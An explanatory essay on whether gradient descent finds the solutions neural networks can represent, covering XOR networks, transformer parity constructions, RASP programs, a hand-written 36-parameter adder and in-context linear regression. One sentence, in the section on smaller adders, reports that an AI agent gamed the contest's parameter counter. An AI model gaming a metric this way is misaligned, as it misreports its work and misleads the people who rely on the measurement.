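# Whether training finds the solutions a neural network could represent, and how to read what it learned from the weights

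## What a network can represent, what training can reach, and what it has learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with a fixed form, called the architecture, and many adjustable numbers, called weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. Engineers usually start with random weights and run a training procedure that gradually changes them until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

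That leaves three questions about any network and task. The first is whether any setting of the weights solves the task. If one does, the architecture has a representable solution. The second is whether training finds such a setting from a random start, and a solution that a stated procedure does find is a reachable solution. The third is how a successfully trained network gets its answers. This is its learned mechanism, which may differ from the one its designers had in mind. Even in a network with nine weights, a proof that a solution exists does not guarantee that training will find it, and a correct answer does not establish how the network produced it.

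### Exclusive or with two hidden units

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two inputs. Its output is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A single unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot compute it. The reason, which Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, sets out, is that no straight line across the plane of inputs puts both 1s on one side and both 0s on the other. Two hidden units between input and output are enough. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied the version with inputs of −1 and +1 and this network:

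$$f(x) = a_1\,\psi(w_1\cdot x + b_1) + a_2\,\psi(w_2\cdot x + b_2) + b, \qquad \psi(z)=\max(0,z).$$

The function $\psi$, known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A positive output counts as 1 and a negative output as 0. Since $\psi(u)+\psi(-u)=|u|$, one choice of weights gives

$$f(x) = |u| - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u = \tfrac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The output is about −0.71 when the inputs match ($u = 0$) and about +0.71 when they differ ($u = \pm\sqrt2$). This short calculation shows that a solution exists.

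Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds a solution the network can represent. Nearly all networks are trained by some form of gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures the network's errors on the examples as a single number, where lower is better. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and each training step moves the weights $\theta$ a short way downhill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because each step depends only on the slope at the current point, training can get stuck in a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it but not the lowest overall. Training can also become very slow on a plateau, or near a saddle point, where the surface is flat but falls away in some directions. The result depends heavily on the initial weights. The seed is the number that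 fixes a run's random initial weights and the order of its data, so repeating the run with other seeds shows how much of the result was due to chance.

Theiss and colleagues trained their two-unit network from 1,000 seeds, for ten million steps each, with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Only 296 runs met their criterion for success, a loss below $10^{-12}$, even though the problem has a solution that can be written on one line. The criterion is strict, because a network with equal margins on the four points needs outputs of about ±28 to meet it. Some of the other 704 runs may still have classified every point correctly.

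Work from the 1990s suggests that whether training reaches a solution depends on the loss and the starting weights as well as the architecture, so a claim that a solution is reachable means little unless it specifies the training procedure. Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, searched the loss surface of a similar network with smooth units and a penalty on large weights. After merging networks that differ only in the order or signs of their units, they found 17 kinds of minimum, of which only 4 classify all four points correctly. Bland, who studied a related network without a penalty, concluded that the surface has exactly sixteen minima, all of them solutions, and that earlier researchers had mistaken other places on the surface for local minima. Bland also reproduces an earlier group's results on starting weights, in which all runs failed when the initial weights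 came from the range ±0.05, none failed at ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed at ±5.

The 296 successful networks were not alike, either. Theiss and colleagues set aside differences that leave the function unchanged, such as the order of the two units, and sorted what remained into six types belonging to two families. In 140 networks the output depends on $x_2 - x_1$, as in the formula above. In the other 156 it depends on $x_1 + x_2$, for example through

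$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2}.$$

One family tests whether the inputs differ, and the other tests whether they sum to zero. For inputs of ±1 these tests are equivalent, and representatives of all six types give identical outputs on the four training points. At (0, 0), which is not a training point, the first formula gives −0.71 and the second gives +0.71, so the two networks return opposite answers. Accuracy on the training points therefore can't distinguish them, but testing other inputs or examining the weights can.

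### Existence proofs and their limits

For decades, theorists have studied which solutions neural networks can represent. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. They put the size of a universal network at 1,058 units or fewer. Their proof chooses every weight. The network stores a stack of binary symbols in the activation $q$ of one unit, as a fraction in base 4. Putting a 0 on the stack changes $q$ to $q/4 + 1/4$, and putting a 1 on it changes $q$ to $q/4 + 3/4$. Units already compute sums of this kind.

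That argument proves a solution exists by giving one point in the space of weights. Gradient descent starts from a different point and follows the local slope. Whether a downhill path connects the two points depends on the loss surface between them, which the proof does not describe.

The same gap appears in theories of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of training small ones on 19 tasks. One theory, TC⁰, limits transformers to what can be computed by a shallow circuit whose gates compare weighted sums with thresholds. It classes 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, and its predictions match the training results on 10. Some of the error arises because the theory is an upper bound, so "easy" means only that the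 theory doesn't rule the task out.

The parity task is to say whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which extends XOR to longer inputs. Hand-written weights can solve it, but the trained transformers failed to fit even their own training examples. With strings of 8 symbols and 65,536 examples, training accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across five seeds, where guessing gives about 50%. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that optimisation is the main barrier. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a proof that transformers cannot learn parity once the inputs are long enough.

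### Inside a transformer layer

Following such cases further requires the parts of a transformer. Its input is a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols. The network keeps one running vector for each position, the residual stream. In the simplest design that vector begins as the sum of two learned vectors, an embedding of the token and an embedding of its position:

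$$x_i = E[t_i] + p_i.$$

Attention treats its input as an unordered collection when it has no position information and every position can draw on every other. Shuffling the tokens then shuffles the outputs in the same way. Some models add position information elsewhere. Rotary encoding, for instance, rotates the queries and keys, described next, by an angle that depends on position.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several heads working side by side. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

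$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}.$$

If the scores are 2, 0 and 0 after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, the first position gets a weight of about 0.79 and each of the others about 0.11. Without the division, scores would grow with $d_k$ and, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls. The sum stops at $i$ because a position in the usual language model can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

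The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream. With several heads, their contributions add up:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The feed-forward part is a small network much like the one for XOR, only wider. It works on each position separately:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_2\,\psi(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2.$$

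Only attention moves information from one position to another. Most models also rescale the vector before each part, which these formulas omit. After the last layer, a final matrix converts each position's vector into a score for every possible output token. Each part adds to the stream without replacing what is there, so later layers can use what earlier ones added, and an analyst can isolate a single head's contribution.

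Within a head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, so they determine how much the head takes from each position. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it moves and how that appears in the stream at the destination. Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case in connection with a programming language for transformers. If $W_Q$ and $W_K are zero, every score is 0, and position $i$ gives the same weight $1/i$ to itself and every earlier position, so the head takes a plain average of their values. If the value is 1 wherever the input symbol is 1, and 0 elsewhere, that average is the fraction of 1s so far, and comparing it with one half shows whether 1s are in the majority. If $W_V$ is changed so that the values mark some other symbol, the head measures that symbol's frequency instead, but the attention map, the table of the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, stays the same.

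### Right answers by another algorithm

Performance is how often a network answers correctly. An explanation of a network is faithful if it describes the computation the network performs, not merely its outputs. For example, "it checks whether the inputs differ" predicts the answers of all 296 successful XOR networks on the training points, but it describes the computation of only the 140 whose output depends on $x_2 - x_1$.

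The same thing happens with algorithms people care about more. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, trained graph attention networks, relatives of the transformer in which attention runs only along the edges of a graph, to carry out textbook procedures. One was breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point, level by level. They also wrote weights by hand that execute the algorithm exactly, so they had a reference for what the attention should look like at each step. On graphs larger than any in training, the trained networks averaged 94.8% accuracy, and the best reached 99.7%. Yet their attention resembled the reference only in the early steps and then drifted away from it. Their predictions of the algorithm's intermediate states were also good only early on. In general Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between how accurate a network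 was and how closely its workings followed the algorithm. (They apply the word "faithful" to the learned algorithm itself, when it matches the intended one.)

This is good evidence that the trained networks don't use one particular implementation of breadth-first search. It is weaker evidence that they don't use breadth-first search at all, since a network could implement the algorithm differently, and it doesn't show what they do instead.

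Networks trained on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up, did worse. They scored about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training but about 12% on larger ones. They had not learned depth-first search in general, and a test limited to the training sizes would have missed that. It is less clear here that training missed a solution the networks could represent, because the hand-written weights in *Mind The Gap* cover breadth-first search and the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, but not depth-first search.

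Comparing the internal activity of two networks can be a misleading way to judge whether they compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues added, duplicated and rescaled hidden units in XOR networks without changing the function the networks computed. When compared by which inputs produced similar activity in the hidden units, two networks computing the same function could look almost unrelated, while two computing different functions could look nearly the same. An added unit with an outgoing weight of zero appears in every measurement of activity but has no effect on the output. To find the activity that affects the output, researchers have to intervene on it, for example by activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run and measures the change in the output.

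## Showing that a solution exists by writing the weights

The one-line XOR formula and Siegelmann and Sontag's simulated Turing machine are both constructions, meaning weights that someone chose to prove that a solution exists. Writing out a construction takes a few lines of algebra for two hidden units, but it can take pages of matrices for a transformer, and the reader has to keep track of what each vector entry holds.

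### Programs that compile to weights

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed writing a program instead. Their language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), has only operations that correspond to parts of a transformer, so a working program is evidence that some transformer can do the task. Every RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds others of the same length with these operations:

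- Elementwise operations work on each position separately. For example, `indices + 1` turns [0, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3].
- `select` applies a yes-or-no test to pairs of positions and produces a table of which positions each one should draw on.
- `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values at each position.

A program reverses a word of $n$ letters by selecting position $n-1-i$ for each position $i$ and aggregating the tokens. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the positions selected for each $i$. If the program selects every position with the same letter as position $i$, the counts for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

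Weiss and colleagues' own compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs. One of their example programs counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. The program needs two layers, because the network must compute the frequencies before it can compare them, and three heads in total. To get a real network for this task, they trained one, penalising it both for wrong outputs and for attention that differed from the program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy, which shows that gradient descent can find a solution of this kind when it is given the attention patterns. Ordinary training doesn't supply them.

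*Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs directly into weights, without training. Roughly, elementwise operations become feed-forward parts, each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head, and the residual stream holds the sequences. ALTA, a later compiler, also supports loops by applying the same layer repeatedly.

RASP is still an idealisation. Its selections are all or nothing, whereas softmax gives every available position some weight. The difference is small when the scores are far apart. If two scores differ by 20, the position with the lower score gets about two billionths of the weight of the other. RASP also lets positions use information from later ones, which language models do not allow. For these models, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L, a causal version of the language with tighter restrictions.

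The elementwise operations hide a bigger assumption, because RASP puts almost no limit on them. Weiss and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate nearly any function. But "large enough" may depend on the length of the input. Parity has a two-line program:

```
ones = length * aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), 1 if tokens == "1" else 0)
parity = ones % 2
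```

The first line of the RASP program for parity counts the 1s, and the second takes the remainder after division by 2. As the count runs from 0 to $n$, that remainder changes $n$ times. A feed-forward part with one layer of ReLU units needs at least $n-1$ units to compute it, so no fixed width works for strings of every length. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, cite this simple program as a case where the theory overpredicts what transformers learn.

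### Whether transformers can represent parity

The best-known negative result concerns a different idealisation, unique hard attention, in which each head draws only on the single position with the highest score. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that no transformer of this kind with a fixed number of layers computes parity at every length. He showed that one can fix some of the input symbols so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the rest. Flipping a free symbol outside that bounded set then changes the parity but not the output.

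Hahn's result for softmax attention is weaker. Changing one of $n$ symbols changes the output by at most order $1/n$, because each symbol has only a small share in an average. The network could therefore still give the right answer every time, but its confidence would fall as strings get longer.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a network that behaves this way. It has two layers and gives its answer at a marker token at the start of the input. Let $N$ be the number of positions, including the marker, and $k$ the number of 1s.

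In the first layer, a head with all-zero queries and keys takes a plain average, which gives $k/N$. The same head also obtains $1/N$, because the marker occurs exactly once. The position encoding supplies $i/N$ at position $i$, and three ReLU units then compute

$$\frac{\max(0,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,k-i) + \max(0,k-i+1)}{N}.$$

This equals $1/N$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else. The network has in effect planted a flag at the position whose number equals the count, with three units however long the string is. The position encoding also contains an entry that alternates between +1 and −1. Using it, one head in the second layer gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even ones. The difference between what the two heads pick up shows whether the flag stands at an odd or an even position. For even $N$ it is

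$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{N^2},$$

where $c$ is any positive constant. A positive $s$ means an odd number of 1s.

The sign of $s$ is always right, but its margin shrinks as the string gets longer. With $c = 1$ and a string of three symbols, $s$ is ±0.095, which the output layer converts into a probability of 0.524 or 0.476. With 999 symbols, $s$ is about ±0.0000015. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found perfect accuracy on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. They also showed that layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its spread, can restore full confidence at any length. This works only if the formula omits the small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero, and every implementation they knew of includes it.

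Their position encoding $i/N$ is another awkward assumption, because it depends on the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed it in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) with a three-layer construction, but every position must be able to attend to every other. In the same year, Yang and colleagues found a two-layer construction in which no position attends to later ones. It uses hard attention, though not the kind in Hahn's theorem, which selects a single position, and it again omits $\epsilon$.

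In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, even with a position encoding that depends on the length. Chiang and Cholak's network has two layers, so two is the minimum. The proof uses sensitivity, the number of single-symbol changes to an input that would change the correct output. Parity has sensitivity $n$ on every string of length $n$. For any function that a one-layer transformer computes, the average sensitivity over all strings of length $n$ grows no faster than $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$. With one layer, each entry of a head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums, and each input symbol adds one term to each sum. The answer therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials in the input bits, and a theorem by Kane limits how often such signs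 flip.

The same paper gives a four-layer construction with softmax attention, no layer normalisation and a position encoding that does not depend on the length. It works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. Like Chiang and Cholak's network, it attends to the position whose number matches the count, but here that position's score exceeds all others by order $n^6$. It therefore receives almost all the attention, and the output stays close to +1 or −1 on long strings. Hahn's $1/n$ limit does not prevent this, because the scores grow with the length. The construction needs a position encoding that includes $i^{10}$, which is $10^{30}$ at position 1,000. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider polynomial growth practical, but their proof uses exact real numbers, and a computer would have to represent small differences between very large scores.

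| Result | Assumptions | Can it compute parity at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn (2020) | Each head draws on one position; any fixed number of layers | No |
| Chiang and Cholak | Softmax, two layers, position encoded as $i/N$ | Yes, with a shrinking margin |
| *A completely uniform transformer for parity* | Softmax, three layers, every position sees all others | Yes, with no stated bound on the position encoding |
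| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | Softmax, one layer | No |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | Softmax, four layers, either direction of attention | Yes, with a very large position encoding |

A softmax transformer with enough layers and a suitable position encoding can represent parity, so Hahn's hard-attention theorem, though sound, can't explain why ordinary transformers fail to learn it. Chiang and Cholak also failed to train a transformer to compute parity.

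### A 36-parameter transformer that adds

A more concrete example is a transformer for addition that is small enough to follow from input to output. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. Entrants may train the weights or write them by hand. A hand-written entry by the contestant alexlitz has 36 parameters by its author's count. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains its design.

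The input is a start token, the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign, with each number padded to ten digits with zeros. The network writes an eleven-digit answer from left to right, adding each digit to its input before writing the next. At each step, it calculates how much of the total it still has to write.

To do so it needs the place value of each digit, and the first layer obtains this from an attention bias. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between two positions. Here the slope is $\ln 10$, the natural logarithm of 10, so each extra step divides the exponential of the score by ten. The head reads values only from the start token, the plus sign and the equals sign. At a distance of $k$ positions after one of these, and leaving aside the others, its weight is

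$$\alpha(k) = \frac{e^{-30-k\ln 10}}{1+e^{-30-k\ln 10}} \approx e^{-30}\cdot 10^{-k}.$$

The first digit of a number gets a weight proportional to 1/10, the second 1/100, and so on. Apart from a common factor, these are the place values of a ten-digit number.

The design depends on the 1 in the denominator, which ordinary softmax lacks. If a head could attend only to the start token, ordinary softmax would give that token a weight of 1 at any distance, so the weight would not decay. The design also depends on the offset of −30, which keeps the denominator within about one part in ten trillion of 1. Without the offset, the weights at distances 0, 1 and 2 would be 0.5, 0.091 and 0.0099, so the first step would divide the weight by 5.5 instead of 10.

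The plus sign restarts the sequence of place values for the second number. The equals sign restarts it one place higher, because the answer has eleven digits, and makes the values negative, so each digit the network writes reduces the remaining total. These three tokens are always eleven positions apart, so the designer knows how much weight an earlier one still has and can correct for it.

Next the network has to multiply each digit by its place value and add up the products. The first layer's gated feed-forward part can multiply two quantities in the residual stream. The second layer's only head gives every position equal weight, so it computes an average rather than a sum. To compensate, another head in the first layer computes the reciprocal of the number of positions (plus one, because of the modified softmax), and the network scales the candidate digits by the same factor. The *TinyAdder*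 code lists five heads in the first layer, but only two do anything.

Finally the network chooses a digit. Let $R$ be the total still to be written and $P$ the place value of the next digit. Each candidate $c$ from 0 to 9 gets the score

$$-\left|R-\left(c+\tfrac12\right)P\right|,$$

and the highest score wins. If $R$ lies between $cP$ and $(c+1)P$, the midpoint of that interval is the nearest one, so the rule picks the largest digit that fits. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value.

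### One sum with a carry

The write-up's example is 7,650,676,663 + 149,460,439. When the network reaches the equals sign, the running total is 7,800,137,102, up to the common factor. The first output digit stands for tens of billions. The total is about 2.8 billion from the midpoint for 0 (5 billion) and about 7.2 billion from the midpoint for 1 (15 billion), so the network writes 0. At the billions place it writes 7, since the nearest midpoint is 7.5 billion. That 7 then enters the sum with a negative sign, leaving 800,137,102.

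The next digit depends on a carry. In the hundred-millions column the two numbers have 6 and 1, which add up to 7. But the digits to the right, 50,676,663 and 49,460,439, add up to 100,137,102, so the correct digit is 8. The midpoint for 8 is 850,000,000, which is 49,862,898 from the remaining total. The midpoint for 7 is 750,000,000, which is 50,137,102 away. The midpoint for 8 is closer by 274,204, so the network writes 8.

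No component of the 36-parameter adder detects the carry, which is already in the total before the network outputs anything. Someone who looked for a carry signal would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network cannot carry. Other constructions handle carries explicitly. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which sets a transformer's weights from the description of a Turing machine, includes a chain of full adders. Each adder takes two bits and an incoming carry, and passes an outgoing carry to the next.

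The digit rule is ambiguous when the remaining total is an exact multiple of the place value, because two midpoints are then equally near. This always happens at the units place, where a remainder of 2 is as close to 1.5 as to 2.5, so the last digit has to round up. Adding half a unit to the total would break every such tie.

### Precision, counting and training

A single activation holds the whole sum, so the network needs at least eleven decimal digits of precision. Single-precision numbers have about seven. Near 7.8 billion, they can represent values only to the nearest 512, so the last digits of the answer would be lost. The adder therefore uses double precision, which has about sixteen digits. Because this precision is also limited, longer padding and rescaled weights could extend the design only to numbers a few digits longer.

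Rounding also affects ALiBi in pretrained models. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, found that the growing bias can push attention weights below the smallest positive number the format can represent. Those weights become zero, and the head can no longer use those positions.

The figure of 36 depends on what counts as a parameter. The author counts 95 non-zero numbers in the dense weight matrices, and 36 after leaving out those that only copy a value. Another version of *TinyAdder* gets to nine by counting repeated numbers once and generating others as a range. AdderBoard's rules exempt fixed position encodings, though the author concedes that the ALiBi slope arguably ought to count. This omission matters because the network needs that slope to work in base ten.

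Smaller adders followed. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a five-parameter adder in one eight-minute run costing $1.05. The adder passed all 10,010 of the contest's tests. In its next session, the agent gamed the parameter counter. Such contests show that very small solutions exist, but the exact sizes depend as much on the rules for counting parameters as on what addition requires.

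None of this shows that training could find the 36-parameter solution. When ks2048 (2026), in *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, asked whether anyone had trained that architecture from random weights, alexlitz did not mention an attempt, but replied that this version is impossible without double precision and so probably a poor target for gradient descent. According to the write-up, the very large output scores would almost certainly make training unstable. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained a 57-parameter adder from random weights to a perfect score on the same test, but it has a different architecture, with one layer and a sinusoidal position encoding.

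## Testing whether training reaches the solution

A construction such as the 36-parameter adder proves that an architecture can represent a solution. Testing whether training reaches one requires training that same architecture from random weights. Adding even one layer, using too few seeds, or testing only on typical inputs can make a reachable solution look unreachable, or the reverse.

### The test in order

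1. Keep the architecture of the construction, with its widths, position encoding and input format, and train it from random weights. If the trained network differs in any of these, its failure may only mean that the changed architecture has no solution, and its success may depend on the change.
2. Repeat the run with many seeds and report the share that succeed. One success shows that the procedure can reach a solution, while failures only limit how likely success can be. If all of $n$ independent runs fail, the result excludes, with 95% confidence, any success rate above $1-0.05^{1/n}$. That is 63% for three runs, 45% for five and 0.3% for 1,024.
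3. Test the trained networks on longer and rarer inputs than those in training. A network that cannot fit its own training examples has found no solution at all. One that fits them but fails on longer inputs has found a different function that agrees with the task on the training data.
4. If runs from random weights fail, copy part of the construction into the network and train the rest. If training now succeeds, the copied parts include something it could not find unaided. Leaving out one part at a time helps to locate it.
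5. Copy in the whole construction and continue training. If accuracy stays perfect, the procedure can keep the solution, and the difficulty lies in getting there. If accuracy falls, those weights are unstable under the procedure, and an ordinary run that came near them might not stay there either.

The rare inputs that matter for addition are sums with long carries. A column passes an incoming carry along when its two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column in ten. A carry that has to cross nine such columns, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, therefore occurs in fewer than one in a billion random sums. A network that failed whenever a carry had to cross three or more of these columns in a row would not have learned to add, but it would still get about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right and pass AdderBoard's 99% threshold.

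The fifth step is useful even when the network makes no errors, because training can still change its weights. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, so the gradient is not zero even when every answer is right. Each training update also uses only a small batch of examples, whose gradient differs from the average over all of them.

### Linear regression from examples in the input

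Training does reach the construction for linear regression. Each input sequence contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden rule $y_i = Wx_i$, then a query $x$ whose $y$ the network has to predict. The rule changes between sequences, so the network has to work it out from the examples while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

A conventional program could start from the guess $W=0$ and take one gradient step on the squared error

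$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2.$$

The gradient at zero is $-\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives $W_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, and the prediction for the query is

$$W_1x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

This has the form of an attention head. The query is $x$, the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$, and each value's weight is the dot product of key and query. The only difference is that ordinary attention would first put the dot products through a softmax. This is why von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, removed the softmax, which leaves what is known as linear attention. In their construction each token holds an $x_i$ stacked on its $y_i$, and the query token has a zero where its $y$ would be. With the starting guess at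 zero, the matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\frac{\eta}{N}I.$$

Because of the minus sign, the query token ends up with $-W_1x$, and flipping its sign gives the prediction. At the other tokens, the minus sign turns each $y_i$ into $y_i-W_1x_i$, the error that remains after the first gradient step, so a second layer with the same weights performs the next step.

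Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are single numbers, the rule is $y=2x$, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and $\eta=0.4$. The head adds $2\times(1\times3)$ and $4\times(2\times3)$ to get 30, multiplies by $0.4/2$ and returns 6, which is correct. But with the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the same weights return 2.4 instead of 6. One step with a fixed learning rate can't be right for every sequence, so the best a single layer of this kind can do is use the rate with the lowest average error.

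Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer from five seeds on sequences of ten examples with ten inputs each, generating new sequences at every step. They then tested the trained layer and the construction on 10,000 new tasks, giving the construction the best learning rate they could find. The two had the same loss and made almost the same predictions.

Equal loss alone would not show that the weights match, so they also compared the weights. Only the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_OW_V$ affect the output, and scaling one up by some factor while scaling the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this factor, they found that the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same loss as either, which would be unlikely if the two solutions were unrelated. Both networks also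 got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, where the fixed learning rate was too big. They show the match in weights only in plots and don't give a figure for the remaining distance, but together these checks make a strong case that training reached the construction.

Trained networks did not always match the first construction this closely. A single softmax head could not do as well as one gradient step. Two softmax heads came closer, because their unwanted terms nearly cancelled. Networks with several linear layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Each layer in these networks also changed the inputs, $x\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^\top)x$, where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a learned number. This evens out how strongly the data vary in different directions, so later steps work better. With two layers that shared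 their weights, the trained network matched a construction that included this change. With five layers that had separate weights, the predictions matched, but averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the loss. The multi-layer networks had learned something better than the first construction, so a mismatch with a construction does not by itself mean that training failed.

When each $x_i$ and $y_i$ came as separate tokens, a two-layer network took about ten times as long to train and matched one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer appears to have copied each $y_i$ next to its $x_i$, which was unnecessary in the original format because each pair already shared a token.

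### Global minima and convergence

Experiments cover only the settings that someone tried, so theorists have looked for proofs. One kind of proof identifies the lowest point of the loss. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found it for one linear attention layer with Gaussian inputs. If the inputs vary equally in all $d$ directions, the best layer performs one gradient step with learning rate

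$$\eta^*=\frac{N}{N+d+1}.$$

For ten examples with ten inputs this is 0.48, and for 1,000 examples it is 0.99. With few examples, the gradient is unreliable, so a shorter step is safer. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes shorter steps along the directions that vary more, which is called preconditioned gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves a related theorem, that every global minimum for one linear attention layer performs one gradient step.

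Neither theorem shows whether training reaches the minimum. Even for one layer, the loss surface is not a simple bowl, because the output multiplies one trained matrix by another. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that, for one linear layer, gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a global minimum if the initial weights have a suitable form and are small enough. The proof averages the loss over all possible sequences, as if the training data were unlimited.

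Less has been proved for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues showed that, with certain weights, a network with many layers performs several preconditioned steps and the gradient of the loss is zero. Such a point may be a minimum or only a saddle point. In their experiments the loss at these points was close to zero, which suggests that they may be global minima.

In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that apply one linear layer repeatedly. They proved that the best weights perform several preconditioned steps and that gradient flow ends up close to those weights. The slope can't become small while the loss is still well above its minimum, so training can't stall there. But the proof's assumptions put much of the answer in place beforehand. Most entries of the two weight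 matrices are fixed at their constructed values, a remaining vector starts at its best value of zero, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. This is closer to the fourth step of the test above than to training from random weights.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the convergence result for regression to softmax attention with very long inputs, where it behaves like linear attention. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer trained by ordinary gradient descent, with steps of finite size, can recover all the weights of a "teacher" network that generates its training examples. After $T$ steps, the loss is within order $1/T$ of the best possible. Their attention weights depend only on the tokens' positions, not on their content,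 and they too assume Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. When they trained a version without the restriction on attention, the weights that the proof leaves out barely moved, which supports the simplification for these tasks.

The evidence that training finds the construction is strongest for one linear layer, where experiments and a convergence proof agree. For the five-layer networks of von Oswald and colleagues, the only evidence is experimental.

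### The smallest trained adder and the smallest hand-written one

AdderBoard, a contest Papailiopoulos maintains, ranks trained and hand-coded adders separately, so we can compare what transformers can represent with what training can find. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded adder on the leaderboard had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. The leaderboard did not yet include the 57-parameter network that Zarechnev describes.

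| Adder | Weights | Parameters | Layers and width | Position information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lokimorty | Hand-coded | 10 | One layer, width 2 | Rotary |
| alexlitz | Hand-coded | 36 | Two layers, width 5 | ALiBi |
| Zarechnev | Trained | 57 | One layer, width 5 | Fixed sinusoidal |
| tbukic | Trained | 62 | One layer, width 3 | Rotary |

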